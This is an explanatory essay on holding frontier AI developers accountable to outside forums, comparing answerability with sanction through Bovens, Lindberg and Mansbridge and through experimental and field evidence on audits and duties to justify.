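# Answerability and Sanction in Holding AI Developers Accountable

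## What does it mean to hold an AI developer accountable?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Anyone with an account can try the models these companies release, but outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them how it trained a model, which safety tests its staff ran, which ones they dropped, what the results were, and whether it uses other models internally that it has never released.

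Governments have a similar problem with their own agencies. *Accountability, Control and Independence*, Madalina Busuioc's study of European Union agencies, starts from the standard point in delegation theory that a specialised body probably knows more than the institutions that gave it its task and can use that advantage for its own ends. Scholars of public administration have written a great deal about how to make such bodies explain themselves, and writers on AI have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

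### The actor, the forum and the three stages

*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, ranks accountability among the most invoked and least precisely used ideas in AI governance. Like many other works on AI, it uses a definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which was written about the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

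The terms apply to AI fairly easily. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers among the actors; courts, supervisors and auditors among the forums; and fines among the consequences. Some authors treat the AI system itself as the actor. Kun (2025) complains in *Can AI be Accountable?* that people too often cannot question today's AI, discuss anything with it or sanction it. Holding the developer accountable is in one respect easier, because a court can summon a company's officers and the company can lose money.

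To see how accountability is meant to work, suppose a developer has published a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In it, the developer promises to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It then releases its next model without running the test.

Bovens divides account-giving into three stages. In the *information* stage, the actor tells the forum what it did, and after a failure it usually has to explain and justify its conduct too. Here the company would report that it dropped the test, who decided this, and why they thought the release was safe anyway. In the *discussion* stage, the forum can challenge both the conduct and the account. A regulator might ask whether the company dropped the test to meet the release date, or why results from an older model should be good evidence about the new one. In the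 *consequences* stage, the forum passes judgement. If the judgement is unfavourable, a fine or disciplinary measure may follow, or something less formal, such as a call for someone's resignation or bad publicity.

Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". Ombudsmen investigate complaints against public bodies, and in many countries they have no formal power to punish, yet they can be very effective at getting people redress. Forums also approve and reward. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points to remedies as another outcome, since people expect somebody to put right a failure in a public service, whether or not anyone is punished for it.

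Answerability and sanction are the parts of the accountability relationship that people most often confuse. *Answerability* is the duty to inform a forum, to explain and justify conduct, and to respond to the forum's questions, so it covers the information and discussion stages. A *sanction*, which is one of several kinds of consequence, is a penalty, binding order or loss that a forum imposes because it judged the conduct or the account inadequate. Usage varies, and *LAAF* applies "answerability" to the whole relationship, including consequences. Scholars also disagree about whether answerability without any possible sanction counts as accountability. Bovens thinks it does not, though he doesn't require the forum to actually punish anyone.

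### Why a private company would owe anyone an account

Bovens had in mind officials and public bodies, which use powers delegated to them. Nobody delegated the building of frontier models to AI companies, so what entitles an outsider to question them?

*Public Accountability* (Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, 2014) gives two grounds on which a forum can demand an account. The first is ownership in a broad sense, which lets citizens question their representatives because the representatives act for them. The second is harm to someone's rights or interests, and it expressly covers harm by firms, such as pollution. A developer's shareholders can appeal to ownership, but the general public has to rely on the second ground, which is easiest to press once harm has occurred. If a developer skips a test, the omission may never hurt anyone, or it may matter only much later and on a very large scale.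 In the meantime, no identifiable victim has a complaint to bring. A law that names a regulator as the forum avoids this problem, because the regulator can ask about the test without having to show an injury.

The obligation can come from a law, but Bovens also accepts informal obligations, as with press conferences, and even self-imposed ones, as with voluntary audits. He excludes actors who are free to give any account they please. Bovens and colleagues describe a middle position they call quasi-voluntary, in which an organisation tightens its own rules to pre-empt regulation it expects. The organisation formally acts of its own accord, but in practice it has little choice. A safety framework that a company published to head off a stricter law would fit this description.

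It can also be unclear who the actor is. Perhaps an engineer ran out of time to prepare the biological weapons test, a manager refused to move the release date, and an executive who knew little about either signed the approval. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the company as a single actor, hold its head responsible for everything, hold any individual member responsible, or try to establish what each person contributed. Bovens considers the last the fairest because it keeps blame in proportion. But courts and administrative bodies often deal with the organisation as a whole, which avoids having to work out from outside who did what.

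### What accountability is often confused with

In *'Accountability'*, Richard Mulgan traced how the word had spread from its core sense of calling someone to account for their actions. Writers had also come to use it for officials' inner sense of duty, controls of every kind, responsiveness to public wishes and democratic dialogue in general. Mulgan found each extension understandable but worried that external scrutiny might come to seem less important. AI companies illustrate this worry well, because a company can publish a lot, consult widely and mean well without ever facing anyone who can insist on an answer.

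**Transparency** is the most common substitute for accountability. A developer that publishes its test results provides information that a forum may later need. Bovens treats transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Readers can draw their own conclusions from the results, but they are not entitled to a reply from the developer.

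**Control in advance** covers permits, instructions, budgets and rules about what an organisation may do. These can shape conduct more strongly than any hearing, but on Bovens's account they are not accountability in themselves, because they include no procedure in which the actor explains itself. Busuioc separates the two by time. Control can come before a decision, as when lawmakers set an agency's mandate, or be continuous, as when they keep steering its decisions, while accountability comes afterwards. Board members and directors of EU agencies told Busuioc how strong continuous control could be. The European Commission usually had a single vote on an agency's board, yet it could stop a proposal by signalling that there would be no money for it. An agency steered this closely has few decisions of its own to explain, so Busuioc concludes that a lack of accountability matters less there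 than in an organisation that decides for itself.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If a regulator had to approve each release, and approved a model that had not undergone its required test, it would later be questioning a decision that was partly its own. If the company alone decides what to release and when, the account it gives afterwards matters much more. A forum doesn't have to wait for a disaster to ask for that account. Skipping the test is itself conduct, and the forum can ask about it the next day. Prior control and later accountability also overlap in practice. Bovens points out that actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their plans, so a hearing after one release may influence the next.

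**Moral responsibility** does not depend on a forum. *Accountability and Responsibility* observes that a teacher may work hard because someone will check or because she wants her students to learn. Only the first reason involves accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) does connect the two ideas, arguing that when someone's blameworthy action harms a person, that person almost always gains a place in the forum and the standing to demand an explanation. But either can exist without the other. A company may owe a regulator an explanation for a test that it had good reason to skip, and its staff may deserve blame for something that no regulator ever hears about.

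**Accountability as a virtue** is the hardest to keep apart from accountability as a mechanism, because both go by the same name. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes the two. People who call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment mean that it behaves openly, fairly and responsively, whereas the mechanism is the relationship between actor and forum. Bovens illustrates the difference with a dispute from around 1940 between the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer about what makes a civil servant responsible. Friedrich trusted in officials' own sense of responsibility and their loyalty to professional standards, while Finer wanted a way to correct and punish them, up to dismissal. Bovens thinks that they were partly talking past each other and that both had a point, because a forum needs some standard of good conduct to judge by, and the standard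 is worth little if nobody can hold officials to it.

An accountability deficit is bad behaviour if accountability is understood as a virtue, but a missing or non-functioning relationship if it is understood as a mechanism. A conscientious developer that nobody may question has no deficit in the first sense and a serious one in the second. The reverse is true of a reckless developer whose regulator questions and fines it after every lapse. Even deserved praise for a company's safety culture does not show whether anyone could act if that culture got worse. From here on, "accountability" means the mechanism.

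### The accountability cube

Accountability mechanisms vary in strength, and a relationship may be strong in one part and weak in another. Brandsma and Schillemans (2013), in *The Accountability Cube*, thought that researchers had spent too much effort on definitions and formal models and knew remarkably little about how accountability works in practice. They proposed scoring each relationship separately on information, discussion and consequences, and using the three scores to place it inside a cube. A relationship in which the actor reports fully, the forum questions it hard and substantial consequences may follow sits in the corner diagonally opposite one with none of these features.

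A single overall grade for accountability could hide weaknesses in its separate parts. In *Accounting for input in comitology committees*, Brandsma surveyed and interviewed the superiors of Dutch and Danish civil servants who sit on the committees that work with the European Commission on putting EU law into effect. The superiors could generally reward or sanction their subordinates, but they did not actively process information about what the subordinates did in Brussels and seldom discussed it with them. An assessment that looked only at the power to sanction would have missed these problems.

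The skipped test can end up in quite different parts of the cube, depending on what happens next.

| After the company skips the test | Information | Discussion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It posts a notice that nobody may question | Some | None | None |
| (b) It must answer a regulator that cannot punish | Yes | Yes | No sanction |
| (c) It must answer a regulator that can punish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
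| (d) It loses a customer that never asked for an explanation | None | None | A loss |

In case (a) the notice provides transparency, but there is no discussion and there are no consequences. The notice may be honest, but the company decided what to put in it, and if the company gives the reason as "scheduling", nobody will learn more than that. If a journalist investigated and embarrassed the company into saying more, which might happen, an informal forum would have begun to form and the scores would rise.

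Case (b) has full answerability. The regulator can ask for the internal messages about the release date and ask again if the first answer is evasive. Sanction is missing, and how much this matters depends partly on who reads the regulator's findings. Bovens notes that consequences need not come from the forum itself: audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but parliaments can put pressure on the minister in charge. The company therefore has something to fear if legislators act on the regulator's report, but if the report is ignored, the company has only had to sit through an uncomfortable meeting.

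The company is fully accountable in case (c), even if the regulator imposes no penalty. The company might show that an outside laboratory had run an equivalent test the week before, and the regulator might accept this and close the file. The regulator could have fined the company or ordered it to withdraw the model, but decided after hearing the explanation that it had no reason to.

Case (d) may well cost the company the most money. Suppose a hospital group hears about the missing test and cancels a large contract. Information and discussion are missing, because the company owed the hospitals no account and they asked for none. The company may never find out why they left, so it could attribute the loss to price and skip the next test too. Bovens does not count financial incentives as accountability for this reason. The loss is also not a sanction in the sense used here, because no forum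 imposed it after judging the company's conduct or its account. Bovens and colleagues remark that elections in large democracies come close to the same pattern, since voters can remove a government but have almost no opportunity to talk to it first. The hospital group could have been a forum, but only if its contract had obliged the company to explain any departure from its safety framework and the group had asked for an explanation before it left.

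## Is a duty to explain still accountability if no penalty can follow?

Suppose a regulator can question the company about its skipped biological weapons test, as in case (b), but cannot punish the company. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether such a company is accountable, and writers on AI have taken up the same disagreement. Much of it is about words, but part of it matters in practice, because a regulator may be able to penalize a company for skipping the test but not for refusing to discuss it, or the reverse.

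### Penalties as part of the definition

In 1999 the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided political accountability into answerability and enforcement. Aston and Zimmer Santos (2022), in *Social Accountability and Service Delivery Effectiveness*, describe this as perhaps the most cited definition in research on transparency and accountability. They quote Schedler's view that forums should "eventually punish improper behavior", and that exposing misdeeds without imposing material consequences will usually look like a weak, toothless and "diminished" form of accountability. Even on this view, the powerless regulator seems to have some sort of accountability relationship with the company, though a poor one. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, makes the same distinction in more neutral terms, calling accountability "soft" if the forum can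 demand answers and "hard" if consequences come with them.

Schedler was writing about politicians, and Aston and Zimmer Santos point out that his definition assumes someone has already abused power and been found out. Penalties matter in that situation. If a minister admits to taking bribes, explains how the payments worked and stays in office, few voters would think the minister had been held to account. But when the regulator first asks about the skipped test, it doesn't know whether the company did anything wrong. Perhaps the staff had discovered that the test measured nothing useful. The regulator has to ask to find out, and the answer is useful even if there is nothing to punish.

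The threat of punishment can also make explanations scarcer. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge, 2005) describes how campaign strategists advise candidates not to respond to attacks, because a response draws attention to the candidate's weakest points. In the 2004 American presidential election, John Kerry never fully answered the attacks on his war record, and George W. Bush never answered the charge that his administration was rewarding companies for moving jobs abroad. Voters could remove either man from politics, but they still got few explanations. A company that expects a fine for anything it admits has a similar reason to let its lawyers speak for it. This doesn't refute Schedler, who wanted both explanation and punishment, but it does mean that strengthening punishment can weaken explanation.

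### Punishing silence rather than the decision

*Mapping accountability* (Lindberg, 2013) reviewed much of the literature and concluded that nearly all of it agrees on five conditions for accountability. The first four describe an actor (the "agent") that has to explain or justify its decisions in some area to a forum (the "principal") that can require it to. The fifth gives the principal the right to sanction the agent for failing to do so.

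The fifth condition is much narrower than Schedler's. The principal must be able to punish a failure to explain, but not necessarily the decision itself. Lindberg gives the example of ombudsmen, who typically cannot punish officials for their actions but can go to court if the officials withhold information. Similarly, politicians can often make a civil servant justify a decision in full but cannot demote or dismiss anyone who followed the formal rules. Schedler's definition fits both examples poorly. The second example matters for AI because a company could make a very risky release decision without breaking any law, and outsiders would still want to know the reasons.

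Some scholars have left sanctions out of accountability. Lindberg objects that decision-makers would then explain only what they were comfortable disclosing, in effect holding themselves to account only as much as they liked. I have not seen a better argument against relying on answerability alone. The company in case (b) is supposedly obliged to answer the regulator, but if nothing happens when it stops answering, it is hard to say what that obligation consists of.

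A completely candid company is an awkward case for Lindberg. It hands over every internal message and tells the regulator that it skipped the test because a competitor was about to release a model, and that it would do the same again. All five conditions hold, yet most people would feel that something is missing. Lindberg treats accountability as only one of several ways to limit power, alongside others such as economic pressure and public shame, so he could reply that what is missing might be a law against skipping tests.

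That reply works only if the two kinds of sanction are kept separate, and Lindberg's wording does not clearly separate them. It lets the principal sanction an agent who does not explain and justify its actions to the principal's satisfaction. A regulator could reject "a competitor was about to release" as a justification and punish the company for failing to give a better one, which would be very close to punishing it for the release. A legislature that wants to grant only the narrow power would have to say so, for example by letting the regulator penalise refusals, delays and false statements but not bad reasons.

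### The view that answering is enough

*Two Mechanisms of Accountability*, by Ylisalo, Herne and Setälä, contrasts two traditions. In the first, which they take from the political scientist James Fearon, one party is accountable to another if it has to act on the other's behalf and the other can sanction or reward it. This definition doesn't require any explanation. In the second, for which they cite Mark Philp among others, accountability rests on the decision-maker's obligation to justify decisions. They designed an experiment around this difference. Players divide money and may have to justify the division, face punishment for it, both, or neither.

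Philp (2009) argues in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* that people often distort the concept of accountability to serve their theoretical models and normative principles, and that some combinations of democracy and accountability can seriously harm politics. A thin definition of accountability, as the duty to answer, has the advantage of leaving the value of penalties an open question. If the definition includes penalties, a regulator without them is defective by definition, whether or not adding them would improve anything.

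Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, also define accountability as answerability, with three necessary conditions: the agent and the forum must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to interrogate the agent, and the forum's scrutiny must limit the agent's arbitrary use of power. Enforcement is instead one of four goals that policymakers may pursue, along with compliance, reporting and oversight. In their view, a regime that lacks one of the four is still an accountability regime, although they call it a surrogate. Kun, by contrast, writes that there is no accountability without sanction.

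The two positions are closer than they look. Kun cites Novelli and colleagues to support a three-part definition that includes sanction, and accepts a sanction either for refusing to provide information or for the conduct the forum has judged. He also matches the sanction stage to the stage of an AI audit when auditors publish their findings. An auditor with no legal powers could therefore meet Kun's requirement by publishing a damning report. This report uses "sanction" more narrowly, so publication alone would not be enough.

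Mulgan's position is also hard to determine. Both Kun and Aston and Zimmer Santos cite him for the view that sanctions are part of accountability. But according to Novelli and colleagues, in later work he names the three stages as information, discussion and *rectification*. A company that ran the missing test after its hearing would have rectified its failure without any penalty.

Kun's main historical example is Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Under clause 61, four barons could bring a complaint to the king and claim immediate redress, and a council of twenty-five could back them with military force. Without that force, the barons would have had little more than a right to complain. But the example also shows the limits of a sanction. The pope annulled the charter within months, at John's request, and civil war followed. The barons could carry out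 their threat only by going to war, so it was a poor way to get answers about smaller matters.

The answerability view has difficulty with a company that changes its mind. Novelli and colleagues say that recognition of the forum's authority comes from the delegation of a task, and that without it accountability is reduced to what Mulgan called "grace-and-favour reporting". Nobody delegated the building of frontier models, so a developer's recognition of a forum may be no more than a promise. If it agrees to answer an outside evaluator's questions and stops when they become embarrassing, then on this definition the accountability relationship has ended just when it was most needed. A penalty for refusing to answer, as in Lindberg's fifth condition, would prevent this.

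### Two powers that a law can grant separately

Applied to the skipped test, the dispute leaves a legislature with four options.

| What the regulator may punish | What the company can do | Who would call it accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Give a vague answer, or stop answering | Philp and Novelli and colleagues, if the duty to answer is genuine; Schedler, in a diminished form |
| Refusals and false answers | Defend a bad decision openly at no cost | Lindberg and Kun as well |
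| The skipped test, with no duty to answer | Say nothing and leave the regulator to prove its case | Few of them, because the company owes no explanation |
| Both | Explain, and possibly pay for what it reveals | All of them |

The last column shows the part of the dispute that is only about wording. If scholars agreed to call the first row "soft accountability", no company would behave differently, but moving from one row to another does change what a company can get away with.

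The two powers also need different rules. Lindberg argues that nobody can be accountable without some standard for judging acceptable behaviour. To punish a developer for failing to answer, a regulator needs a deadline, a list of documents and a requirement to tell the truth. Punishing the skipped test requires a standard for adequate testing, which is much harder to write while researchers are still working out which tests are informative. A legislature could therefore reasonably introduce the first power before it is ready to define the second.

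If a law penalizes both the conduct and the failure to explain it, the sizes of the two penalties matter. Suppose the fine for skipping a required test is $10 million and the regulator has a 30% chance of proving the breach without the company's help. A full answer costs the company $10 million, while silence costs it an expected $3 million plus the fine for silence. A company that cared only about fines would stay silent unless the fine for silence exceeded $7 million. In general, with a fine *C* for the conduct and a probability *q* of proof without cooperation, the fine for silence has to exceed (1 − *q*)*C*. Real companies also care about their reputations and their relations with the regulator, but a heavy penalty for conduct can still undermine a duty to explain if the penalty for silence is small.

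### When can a forum do without the threat?

Some people explain themselves without any threat of a penalty. Mansbridge mentions the US Supreme Court, which deliberates in secret but publishes its reasons and the facts behind them. Justices are not fined for badly argued opinions. According to Mansbridge's explanation of when this works, the need for sanctions depends on who is giving the account.

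The standard theory of political representation assumes that representatives would act differently if voters did not threaten to remove them. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) offers an alternative, the *selection model*, in which voters choose someone who already wants to go in the direction they want and then mostly leave that person alone. The agent must want to act much as the principal wishes, for reasons that do not depend on the principal's threats, and the principal must have good information about those reasons or about past conduct that reveals them. The agent also needs a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Mansbridge argues that the model is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly.

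If these conditions hold, tight control can do harm. Mansbridge relies on psychological research into motivation, including an experiment by Edward Deci in which people solved puzzles over three sessions. Nobody was paid in the first session, and one group was paid in the second. When the experimenter left the room during the third, that group solved fewer puzzles than the others. Mansbridge infers that officials who believe in their work will also do it less well under close supervision. But the experiment tested payments to individuals, so it is weak evidence about how a company responds to a regulator's threats.

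Mansbridge does not want to abolish sanctions either, because even a system of well-motivated officials needs modest monitoring and punishment to keep it from unravelling. It also needs *deliberative accountability*, in which both sides can ask and respond. Mansbridge proposes, for example, that citizens could petition for a public hearing where the officials behind an unpopular policy would have to face questions.

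Mansbridge was writing about legislators and civil servants, but the conditions can be applied to frontier developers. The companies' stated missions are an encouraging sign of shared aims. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also worried there that the late stages of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. In such a race, the need for revenue and the fear of falling behind can pull a company away from its mission even if its leaders are sincere. Sincerity may even make things worse. Mansbridge warns that officials can come to think their own agency's mission more important than an informed member of the public would. The staff of an AI company might likewise convince themselves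 that skipping a test is justified because the world is safer with their company in the lead.

The condition about information is harder to meet. Voters can look up how a legislator voted, whereas outsiders learn about a developer's safety decisions mostly from the developer. A good record with earlier models would be some evidence, but the temptation to cut corners may grow as the models become more valuable.

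Mansbridge also wants voters to be able to keep or remove their representatives fairly easily. The public never chose the frontier developers and cannot replace one with another. Investors, customers and employees do make such choices, but not on the public's behalf. A licensing system would come closer to public selection if the government could refuse or withdraw licences.

Frontier developers are hard to monitor and face unpredictable decisions. In Mansbridge's theory, these are reasons to choose an agent carefully and then trust it, provided it has the right aims. If its aims are uncertain, a mistaken choice could go unnoticed for a long time because the agent is hard to monitor. The theory therefore gives little support for leaving these companies without sanctions, at least while outsiders cannot verify their motives.

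Mansbridge's theory may fit some people inside AI companies better than it fits the companies. A safety researcher who took the job to prevent disasters could well meet her first condition, and colleagues can judge that researcher's competence and honesty up close. If the researcher expects personal punishment for every problem that comes to light, fewer problems may reach the regulator. A law could therefore penalize the company and protect employees who report failures candidly.

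## Does having to answer change behaviour, and what does a penalty add?

Schedler's insistence on punishment and Mansbridge's doubts about it both depend on how people behave when somebody can question or punish them. Psychologists and economists have studied this in laboratories, villages and workplaces. Their results are hard to compare because a real audit or hearing usually combines several things that could each improve behaviour. Officials have to explain what they did, someone checks the explanation against the facts, the public may hear about it, and a penalty may follow.

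### When does expecting questions improve judgement?

Psychologists have mostly studied the duty to explain separately from penalties. In a typical experiment, the researcher tells some participants that they will have to justify their judgement to somebody, and compares them with participants who were not told this. Nobody is fined for a poor answer, although the fear of looking foolish is itself a small penalty.

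Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when having to justify oneself weakens a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Judgement tends to improve when people do not know what their audience thinks, learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to explain themselves, and expect questions about how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

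Whether people know the audience's views matters because people like to save effort. They can adopt the audience's position if they know it, but otherwise they have to imagine objections from several directions, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". Timing matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps, which he called "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", also requires people to respect whoever will question them.

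The hearing about the skipped biological weapons test does not meet most of these conditions. The company has already released the model, so its managers have a decision to defend, and they can easily guess that the regulator favours testing.

Having to answer to others can also make people less accurate. For *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown asked account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Safety researchers at an AI company answer to their own executives long before the company answers to a regulator, so similar pressure could shape a safety report before any outsider reads it.

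Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, were more positive than Tetlock. They collected 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016 and found many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. Most commonly, people took longer to decide. But 83% of this research took place in laboratories, and 73% of it used students, who respond more strongly to accountability than professionals do. Their conclusion may not conflict with Tetlock's, since an experimenter can provide a neutral audience and warn people early more easily than a government can.

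Schillemans (2022) tried a more realistic task in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. He gave 86 students and 77 professional regulators a file on a bankrupt semipublic organisation, with nine pieces of evidence suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it and nine suggesting the opposite. They had limited time and could not take notes. They then estimated how likely mismanagement was and justified their estimate from memory. Schillemans told some of them beforehand that somebody would assess their judgement, but this made no difference, apparently because many of them missed or disregarded the message.

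He then repeated the task with 85 judges and other legal professionals, and this time told some of them that they would have to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. Those who were told this remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the others, but were no better at weighing the two sides. No formal penalty was at stake, so this comes close to isolating the effect of answerability. Judging from the failed first attempt, a company's legal duty to explain its safety decisions will probably not make an engineer who has barely heard of it test a model any more carefully.

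### Should the questions be about the process or the outcome?

Lerner and Tetlock's preference for questions about process makes most sense when luck plays a large part in outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers considered intelligence analysts in a 2011 chapter for the US National Academies. World events are hard to predict, so a system that judges analysts only by whether they were right can reward the lucky ones. The danger of judging people by process is that they learn to go through the approved steps without thinking.

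Experiments comparing process and outcome accountability do not favour process as clearly as this reasoning suggests. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis by nursing researchers at the University of Haifa, combines nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants. Overall, outcome accountability did better by 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outcome accountability did better in the experiments with complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better in those with simple tasks, by 0.96.

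This is a weak argument for judging developers by results, even though decisions about releasing AI models are certainly complex. Only three experiments used simple tasks, and the researchers rated inventing ideas for new products as the simplest task of all. Results still varied enormously within both groups. The table of studies also gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments. This appears to be an error, because the total would be well above 1,080 if both entries were right.

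One of the complex tasks was a forecasting tournament, which resembles AI safety more than most laboratory work does because forecasters also have to judge an uncertain future. Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared forecasters who answered for their methods, for their accuracy or for both, and concluded that the two kinds of accountability complement each other. Forecasters could be judged on accuracy because the answers to their questions were known soon enough to score. A developer's judgement that a model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe may never be scored, or may be scored only when it turns out to be wrong.

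### Separating the explanation from the penalty

Economists usually pay participants according to their choices, but participants may also feel that they have to justify those choices to the experimenter. Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, varied the two separately. Expecting to have to justify a choice made people less likely to change their minds when they saw the same options in different words. Money had no such effect, but it did make people less inclined to gamble to avoid a loss, which having to justify the choice did not. Increasing the stake therefore does not simply strengthen the effects of having to explain a choice.

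Vieider's participants had money at stake, but nobody fined them for a bad explanation. Ylisalo, Herne and Setälä came closer to testing such a penalty in the experiment mentioned earlier. Their 216 participants, mostly students, played in groups of three. Two senders could each pass up to 12 points to a responder. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the responder chose how much to give back to each sender. Some responders had to write a justification that the senders would read, some faced senders who could give up one point to take away three of theirs, and others faced both conditions or neither. Each person played six rounds, with new partners each time.

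| What the responder faced | Average points each sender sent | Average points returned to each sender | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.70 | 8.00 | 47% |
| Possible punishment | 6.20 | 9.06 | 49% |
| Duty to justify | 6.89 | 9.82 | 48% |
| Both | 7.33 | 11.73 | 53% |

The statistical evidence is weak for the apparent pattern, in which justification does more than punishment and the two together do best. In the first round, before anyone had earlier rounds to react to, the duty to justify had an almost significant effect on both sending and returning, while the threat of punishment had none. The effect on returns disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much each responder had received. Over all six rounds, neither the duty nor the threat had a significant effect on either amount.

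Punishment had a clearer effect on what the responders wrote. Some admitted keeping the money out of self-interest when they had to justify themselves but could not be punished, but nobody admitted this under the threat of punishment. A few wrote nothing instead, and senders spent an average of 7.46 points punishing them, compared with 1.05 points for responders who said they were returning generosity in kind. The stated reason also matched the actual division less often under threat, in 54.5% of cases compared with 67.3%, although a difference of this size could just about be chance.

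So the penalty made the explanations sound better and may have made them less honest. In this game that did little harm, because the senders could see exactly how much the responder had kept. A regulator questioning an AI company, by contrast, often depends on the company's explanation to find out what happened.

### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

The best-known field experiment on this subject is Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), which studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $9,000 per project.

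All of these villages already had an accountability procedure that was strict on paper. The team building the road received its money in three instalments. To get the second and third, it had to explain its spending at an open village meeting, and those present had to approve the account. But usually only 30 to 50 people came, out of an average adult population of about 2,500, and most of those who came belonged to the village elite.

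Olken hired engineers to find out where the money went. They dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. In villages where nobody had announced an audit, about 28% of the reported spending on the main items was missing. A duty to explain, backed by the power to stop the next payment, had not prevented substantial theft.

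Villages in randomly selected areas learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would definitely examine their project, compared with a normal chance of about 4%. Missing spending fell to about 19%. Olken puts the effect at around eight percentage points, though his estimates for total spending range from 4.8 to 9.1 depending on the method and which costs he included, and the lowest could be due to chance. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those that only expected an audit at the end, so the effect probably came from the prospect of an audit.

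The experiment does not separate the effects of answerability, publicity and sanction, so it is hard to say what the officials feared. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. But the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting, officials who had stolen money sometimes had to return it in front of their neighbours, and the village could lose future funding. Village heads also had elections to think about. The audits worked best where the head faced an election within two years, with only about 6% of the money missing in those villages. Olken concludes that audits may be more effective when the punishment is heavier. However, he did not assign the election dates at random, so villages with an election coming up could have differed in other ways. The experiment does establish that independent checking, public exposure and some risk of punishment together achieved a good deal that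 the existing duty to explain had not.

The auditors seldom caught anyone stealing. They found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually procedural, such as missing receipts or a purchase without proper tenders. The findings were still informative, because villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. Officials also adapted. More project jobs went to their relatives in the audited villages, and the auditors did not check who was working on the road.

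Olken also tried to strengthen the village meetings. In about two thirds of the villages, his team had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting, and in half of these villages the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but on average the amount of missing money hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in checking, but not missing materials. The comment forms helped only where schools, rather than the village government, handed them out. A bigger audience was not enough if its members had little reason to check the accounts, or if officials could influence who was in it.

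Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption*, a later paper with the same main title as his, and think he underestimated the effect of the meetings. They looked separately at villages that expected an audit and villages that did not. The averages for villages where schools distributed the invitations show the difference.

| Share of spending missing | No audit announced | Audit announced |
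|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

On these figures, wider meetings did almost as well as auditors, but only where no audit was planned. Villagers who knew about an audit were less likely to attend, speak or bring up corruption, perhaps because they assumed the auditors would deal with it. The groups behind these averages are fairly small, and distribution through neighbourhood heads had no such effect, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a strong forum can weaken a less formal one. A regulator with impressive powers might lead journalists and outside researchers to look less closely at a company, leaving everyone dependent on how well the regulator does its job.

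Reviews of similar programmes elsewhere add little certainty. Waddington and Sonnenfeld (2019), in *Does incorporating participation and accountability improve development outcomes?*, examined 35 programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found that services often improved when users dealt directly with providers. MIT GovLab's *Information and accountability evidence reviews* (2020) found only 43 studies of how information affects government accountability, disproportionately from a few regions and sectors.

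### Legal risk and publicity

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the lottery to compare municipalities that had been through an earlier audit with others that had not. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and increased the likelihood of later legal action by about 20%. Mayors might have behaved better because they feared the voters or because they feared the courts. An audit affects both, so the lottery cannot separate them, and the paper instead uses a model of mayors' decisions. In the model, most of the improvement came from consequences other than losing votes, which suggests that legal risk was the main reason. This is some of the better evidence that sanctions matter, but the division between voters and courts depends on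 the model's assumptions being right.

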